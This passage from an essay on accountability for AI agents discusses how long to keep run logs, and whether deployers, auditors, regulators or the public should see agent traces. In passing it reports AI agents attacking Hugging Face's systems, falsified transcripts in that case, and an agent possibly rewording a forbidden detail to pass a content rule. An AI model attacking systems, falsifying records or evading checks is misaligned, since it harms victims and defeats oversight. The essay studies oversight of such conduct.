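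Suppose that, under this schedule, the email's recipient complained after a year. The log would show that version 7 of the content rule passed draft 2, but not whether it should have. The recipient might still have the email, and if its keyed hash matched the one in the log, the auditor could rerun the rule on that copy. The first draft would be gone, so nobody could find out whether the agent had reworded a forbidden detail. The firm could reduce this loss by keeping records of runs with blocked actions longer than those of ordinary runs.

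### Who else may read the log

If only the deployer can read the log, the data stays in one place and an investigation can begin at once. The deployer also knows the system best, and most faults are too small to involve anyone else. But the recipient of the email would have to trust the firm to investigate itself, and so would the employee if the firm blamed them. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to contest an agent's actions afterwards. People can't do this effectively if the deployer controls all the evidence.

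An independent auditor can read everything in confidence and publish a conclusion without disclosing the account number. The auditor may also find problems that the firm missed or preferred not to mention, such as the falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case. Critics usually object that the firm chooses the auditor and sets the terms, as OpenAI did when it kept control over what METR could publish. A contract signed before any incident would help if it let the auditor select the runs, ask for missing records and publish findings that the firm disputes. A full audit would still cost too much for a complaint about one email, but an industry ombudsman who charged firms a fixed fee could handle such complaints more cheaply.

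Regulators can demand evidence without waiting for a firm to invite them, compare incidents at different firms and order changes. Under Article 73, the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. But European regulators depend on providers to recognise a serious incident and report it, and the EU has admitted that national supervision is behind schedule. A regulator that collected full logs from many firms would also become an attractive target for attackers.

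In the United States, officials can use general legal powers without waiting for a law on AI. The Next Web reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents after the attack, and that Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena some weeks later. Such demands can stop a company from deleting records, but they don't help if the company never made them.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to go further and require firms to publish agents' traces, showing what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Outside researchers could then test competing explanations, such as those for why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Other organisations could also search their own logs for the server names and methods that appear in the traces, which matters most for victims who don't yet know that an agent entered their systems.

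But traces of a serious attack contain working attack commands, stolen credentials and other people's data. Removing all of this from so many long transcripts would be slow and error-prone. Firms might also record less if they expected to have to publish their records. In the email case, publishing the full trace would disclose the account number again, to the public.

Publishing traces therefore makes sense only for serious incidents that affect people outside the firm, and only after a delay. The firm could give the full trace to the regulator immediately, fix the weaknesses and notify the victims, then publish a redacted version. An auditor with access to both versions should check the redactions, because the firm could remove evidence of its own mistakes along with its customers' data.
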